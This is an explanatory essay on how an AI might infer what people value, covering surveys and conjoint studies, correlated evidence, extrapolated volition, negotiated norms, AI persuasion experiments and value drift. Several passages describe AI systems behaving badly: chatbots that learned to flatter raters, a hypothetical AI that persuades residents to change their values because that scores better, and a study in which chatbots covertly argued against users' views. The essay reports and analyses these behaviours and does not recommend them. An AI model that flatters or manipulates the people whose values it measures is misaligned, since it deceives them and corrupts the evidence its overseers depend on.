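In all 14 countries covered by the three conjoint studies, the average respondent was more likely to choose a society if it had free elections. This is good evidence that people in many countries want to choose their government. It is especially persuasive in China and Egypt, where fear would make people less willing to favour free elections. The studies may overstate the preference in countries where people feel they ought to praise democracy, though respondents can partly hide an unpopular view because the societies differ in many ways.

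The average preference can be positive even when most people don't share it. If 40 people in 100 always choose the society with elections, and the other 60 lean slightly against it and choose it 45% of the time, that society gets 67% of the choices. A small average effect like China's could come from many people who care a little or a few who care a lot. Adsera and colleagues estimate that a sizeable share of people in China, India and Singapore put little or no value on free elections.

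The prices also apply only to elections, and authoritarian rule affects people in other ways. A shopkeeper in Shanghai might give up voting for a modest rise in income and still be horrified if the police detained her son for joking about a leader. Chu and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They included severe repression of speech and protest, which deterred people from choosing a country about as much as being poor there did.

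## Combining sources that disagree

An AI trying to find out what people in a country want could combine surveys, votes, protests, emigration and the predictions of language models. It first has to work out how strongly each source supports an answer and whether the same mistake could have affected several of them.

### Multiplying the evidence

Take the hypothesis that most people in some country would keep their present government in a free vote, and give it even odds at the start. A survey, a count of social media posts and a language model's prediction all suggest that it is true. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If their errors are independent, the learner multiplies the ratios:

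odds afterwards = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%

Now suppose that the survey's respondents and the people who wrote the posts and the model's training text all got their opinions from the same censored press. The posts and the prediction then only repeat the survey's evidence, so the odds stay near 3 to 1, or 75%. That figure assumes the press is more likely to report support when the support is real. If the press would report support either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

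A learner that isn't sure whether its sources share a cause can include the cause in its model. Write b for what the press is doing: leaving people to judge for themselves, turning everyone towards the government, or turning everyone against it. Then

P(e₁, e₂, e₃ | V) = Σ P(b | V) × P(e₁ | V, b) × P(e₂ | V, b) × P(e₃ | V, b), added up over every b

Even a small chance of a shared cause makes a large difference. In this table each source is right 75% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that the press determines what all of them show:

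| Sources, all pointing to "yes" | Odds if certainly independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Once four sources agree, each additional source that agrees makes the learner less confident. Ten independent sources that are each wrong a quarter of the time would all be right only about 6% of the time, so if all ten agree, their answers probably share a cause.

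When the sources give numbers, the learner may average them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a result called the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the sources − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the sources and their own average. Say that 60% of people support a law and three methods put the figure at 90%, 58% and 50%. Their average is 66%, which is only 6 points out, while the individual methods are out by 14 points on average. If all three had given 90%, the diversity would be zero and averaging would not help. An AI can calculate the diversity without knowing the true figure, but it can't calculate the errors that way, so it can't use the formula to find out how wrong its average is.

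### Disagreement as a test

If two methods with different weaknesses give different answers, at least one of them is probably biased, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In Russia, researchers needed placebo lists, which asked about people whom respondents had little reason to lie about, to show that the list experiments were probably at fault.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share a bias that neither reveals. When choosing what to measure next, a learner should therefore look for methods whose errors are small and different from those of the methods it has already used. If a learner starts at even odds, a survey with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1. A second survey with all the same errors would add nothing, but a crude independent measure with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the odds to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%.

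Sources sometimes disagree even when none of them is biased. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that don't fit standard models of rational preference. People who are unsure what they want may give different honest answers on different days.

### When habits, statements and votes conflict

Martin buys the cheapest eggs, which come from caged hens. He says in a survey that keeping hens in cages is wrong, and he votes for a ban that would make his eggs more expensive. If an AI assistant takes over his shopping, it has to decide which eggs to buy.

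Part of the conflict may not be real. One box of eggs makes almost no difference to how hens live, while a ban would affect millions of them, so Martin could sensibly support the ban and buy cheap eggs until it passes. But if he also says that he means to buy free-range eggs and is annoyed with himself whenever he doesn't, his habits do conflict with his statements. Writers on AI alignment disagree about what the assistant should follow in that case.

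The case for following Martin's choices comes from a tradition in economics that, as Li describes it, uses the satisfaction of preferences as a proxy for welfare, on the grounds that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Martin also spent money on his purchases, whereas answering the survey was free, and an assistant that copies his purchases can't overrule him with its own judgement. Critics reply that preferences can rest on false information or a lack of options. A picture of a meadow on the box, for example, may mislead Martin about what he is buying. A defender of this view could count only free and informed choices, but a record of purchases doesn't show which ones those are.

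If the assistant followed Martin's considered statements, he could explain his choices. Li distinguishes thin values, which come with little justification, from thick values, which include the reasons behind them. "Prefers cheap eggs" is thin, and could come from habit, poverty or advertising. If Martin explains that he cares about hens but is saving for a deposit on a flat, the assistant learns to switch to higher-welfare eggs once he has the deposit. But social desirability bias may shape his explanation, and more time to think may only help him rationalise what he already does.

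Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should follow people's aspirations, not their flaws. People say they want AI to be honest, but they reward flattery when they rate its answers. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train an AI to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within three limits: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI can't break a limit to get a better result. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and it may not exaggerate how well a medicine works, even if that would get the patient to take it. Within those limits, it should adapt to people's different values. Martin's assistant would presumably tell him the truth about the hens and leave the choice to him.

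They mainly argue that many common values are harmful. They cite UNICEF figures suggesting that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. An AI that copied what parents do would therefore endorse hitting children more often than one that asked parents for their views. Some of their other evidence is weaker. About nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections is common, but this doesn't show that they approve, because people who hate the practice would also say it is common.

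Critics object that the four requirements, which include accuracy and honesty, are themselves the values of one culture. Kazeev and Phan answer that each can be checked against something other than public opinion, as accuracy can be checked against reality. But checking a statement against reality doesn't show whether accuracy matters more than comforting a dying man. Kazeev and Phan accept that relying on such checks is a choice made within a tradition. Their requirements may also allow more than they intend. Hitting children at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions, and they let the user's goal determine what counts as competent help. If a parent's only goal is obedience, none of the four requirements clearly rules out advice to hit the child.

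### Following what people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were better informed, had thought for longer and were closer to their own ideals. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. "Coherent" means the AI acts on the wishes people would then share.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains the idea with a friend who asks for orange juice. The refrigerator has lemonade but no orange juice, so you bring lemonade, because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. The article extends this by imagining the person with more facts, more arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control. For example, someone who wants to outlaw green shoes might change their mind if they saw how much of that wish was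 bitterness towards the people who wear them.

The main argument for the proposal is that people's present values may be badly wrong. Ancient Greeks programming a powerful AI might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Although they couldn't have listed our values, they could have told it to do what they would want after learning and thinking more. We may need to give an AI the same instruction, in case our own values are mistaken.

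The lemonade case is easy because only one fact is missing. For Martin, the AI would have to predict what he would buy after visiting the farm and hearing the best arguments on both sides, and the answer might depend on whether he met the farmer or the campaigner first. Arbital's proposal would exclude arguments that change people's minds without being valid, but somebody has to decide which ones those are. Predicting how a whole society would develop is harder still, because small early differences can grow into large ones. There would also be no way to check that prediction, whereas Martin can tell the AI if it buys the wrong eggs.

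Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that when people change their minds by learning or reasoning, an AI could try to follow their better-informed preferences. But people's preferences also drift, or change because they choose a new way of life. Someone who joins a monastery may be no better informed than before, so the AI can't choose between their earlier and later preferences by picking the better-informed ones.

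### Replacing preferences with agreed norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards that suit its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. They accept that an AI can learn a simple reward function for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are used to trading comfort against time. But they think a general assistant that helps someone for years should follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. For Martin, that might mean buying the eggs he ordered and reminding him once of what he said he wanted.

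Human professions already work somewhat like this. In Li's example, nurses tend to focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, while doctors focus on diagnosis and treatment. Averaging their preferences would blur the difference between two useful roles. *Alignment is social* similarly argues that societies get people to behave well by agreeing on which actions are acceptable, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences.

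Kazeev and Phan reply that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful norms. If every party thinks jobs should go to relatives, a fair negotiation could produce a hiring assistant that favours relatives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the people who lose those jobs have a stake too, but someone must first decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if the parties can't agree. An AI would also need evidence of which norms people accept, and fear or politeness can distort that evidence too.

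This approach seems the most practical of the five for everyday assistants, because people can read a written standard and argue about it before anyone applies it. It is less helpful when an AI must choose between futures that no agreed norms cover.

### Why more data can't settle the choice

Suppose an AI knew every purchase Martin will ever make, every answer he would give, how he would vote, what he would think after a thousand years of reflection and which norms he would accept. Supporters of all five views could agree on all these facts and still disagree about which eggs to buy. The views do not differ in their predictions about what Martin will do, so no observation can favour one over another.

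Asking Martin which view to follow doesn't avoid the problem. If he says "do what I say, not what I do", the assistant has a reason to obey only if it already gives his statements priority over his habits. Designers therefore need another normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Data can still reduce the number of cases where the choice matters. If Martin buys the cheap eggs because he misread the label, correcting the mistake may make his habits match his statements. Many decisions are also the same whichever source an AI relies on. For example, it could infer from his habits, his answers or his votes that it should not poison his water. An AI could act in those cases, and ask or leave things as they are in the others.

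### An AI can change the values it measures

So far, Martin's values have been there for the assistant to discover. But an assistant that talks to him every day can also change them. Consider an AI with the goal of satisfying a town's values, whatever they are. The residents want a swimming pool, and it has two plans:

| Plan | Score by residents' values before | Score by residents' values after |
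|---|---|---|
| Build the pool | 8 | 8 |
| Persuade residents to love the car park they already have | 2 | 10 |

If the AI scores its plans by the values people end up with, it will choose plans that persuade people to change their values. This is called the mutable values problem. An AI with a fixed goal, such as building pools, would normally have a reason to keep that goal. Here the goal refers to people's values, so the AI can change those values without changing its goal. Training may produce this behaviour even if nobody intends manipulation, as it did when chatbots learned to flatter people for ratings.

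The obvious solution is to score every plan by the values people had beforehand. Arbital's theory supports this with the example of a pill that makes you want to kill people. Killing would still be wrong after you took it. By the same reasoning, persuading the residents doesn't make the car park better.

However, an AI that always used today's values would hold future generations to our mistakes, and would have no guidance on technologies we have never considered. Averaging people's values over several decades would only slow the manipulation. An AI also couldn't follow an instruction not to influence people at all, since anything people use every day affects them. Even chess programs have changed how people feel about chess. Designers would therefore need a separate standard for acceptable influence, which Baum calls for, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how to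 set one.

### How much AI can persuade people

The problem is more serious if AI is good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The table compares the effects with those of a chat about something unrelated:

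| Persuader | Shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| The best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

In another experiment, AI raised the amount people gave to charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

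The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. So the fact that an AI changed someone's opinion isn't good evidence that the person is now better informed.

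These were paid conversations about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks, randomly divided the voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

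The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. The hidden persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The subject came up in only about 3% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People in this group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

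This is reassuring about secret campaigns by chatbot companies, but less so about value learning. An AI that consults people about their values holds long conversations on a set topic, and persuasion worked under those conditions. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An interviewer with a slight slant could therefore affect the answers it collects.

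Measuring average opinions may also miss part of an AI's effect on people. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but that AI failed to make them more confident when it tried. If an AI judged how much people care by how firmly they answer, it would conclude that they cared less after talking to it.

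### Keeping up with changing norms

People's values also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, such as an ageing population or a new technology. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of what happens when everyone has a personal assistant during such changes. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would work best in present conditions. Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes, each step is

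new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant updates its picture at speed λ. The user learns from experience at speed w, but the assistant also pulls the user towards its picture, which is always slightly out of date, with strength α. If E moves steadily at speed v, the user ends up behind it by

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

and the assistant's picture ends up v/λ behind the user. With the paper's standard settings for v and w (0.002 and 0.05), the formulas give:

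| Assistant's influence, α | Assistant's updating speed, λ | User's lag behind conditions | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | – | 0.040 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.240 | 0.100 |

An assistant that updates slowly can hold its user back a great deal. In the third row, the user's lag is twice what it would be without the assistant, yet the assistant's estimate of the user's values is off by only 0.02. Users in the model rely on an assistant as long as it matches their own values, so here they would use it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Agreement is misleading here too, because the assistant matches the user partly by having influenced them.

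The model supports faster updating and less influence, but this conclusion is partly built into its assumptions. In the model, the assistant can only pull people towards the past, so any influence slows them down. A real assistant might help someone adapt by explaining what has changed. The model also treats fitting in with present conditions as success, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. For example, an assistant that slowed people's adjustment to a dictatorship might help them.

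Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing rules that apply to everyone in numbered versions, with the reasons for each, so that the people affected can challenge them. This would leave a record of when and why a rule changed, which a continually updated model of users wouldn't provide.

### Protecting the evidence

Surveys, votes and letters from before an AI's release can't contain its influence, so developers should keep them as a baseline. If people's answers change sharply after the release, developers have reason to investigate whether the AI caused the change. But old records go out of date and contain earlier distortions, such as censorship and prejudice. They are most useful where values change slowly, and least useful for choices that only the new technology makes possible.

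A new survey by another polling company isn't an independent measure of people's values if its respondents have all talked to the same AI, because it shares the old survey's error. A better method is to leave a random group without the AI, or with a version that doesn't discuss the subject, and compare their answers with everyone else's, as Velez and colleagues did. The difference estimates the AI's effect, which the learner can subtract. Small effects are hard to detect, though. With 2,566 people, the study's margin of error for support for the payment was nearly 3 points either way, so a shift of 1 point a year could go unnoticed for some time. People in the comparison group also talk to friends who use the AI, so it may influence their answers too.

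Velez and colleagues also recommend auditing what a chatbot says. An outside body could send it the same questions every week and check whether the slant of its answers changes. This would detect a change in slant without waiting for it to affect public opinion, but it would miss influence that depends on what the chatbot knows about each user.

Asking people again after some time would remove much of the effect of a single conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from their main experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. For an important decision, an AI could wait several months before accepting a new opinion as settled. This works only if people don't have similar conversations in the meantime, and people who use the AI every day are unlikely to avoid them. Waiting also can't separate manipulation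 from learning, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

A second interview could be more informative if someone other than the AI conducted it. The interviewer could show people what they had said before, what the AI had told them and which of its claims were false, then ask whether they still held the new view. If they did, there would be more reason to treat the view as their own, though the new interviewer could influence them too.
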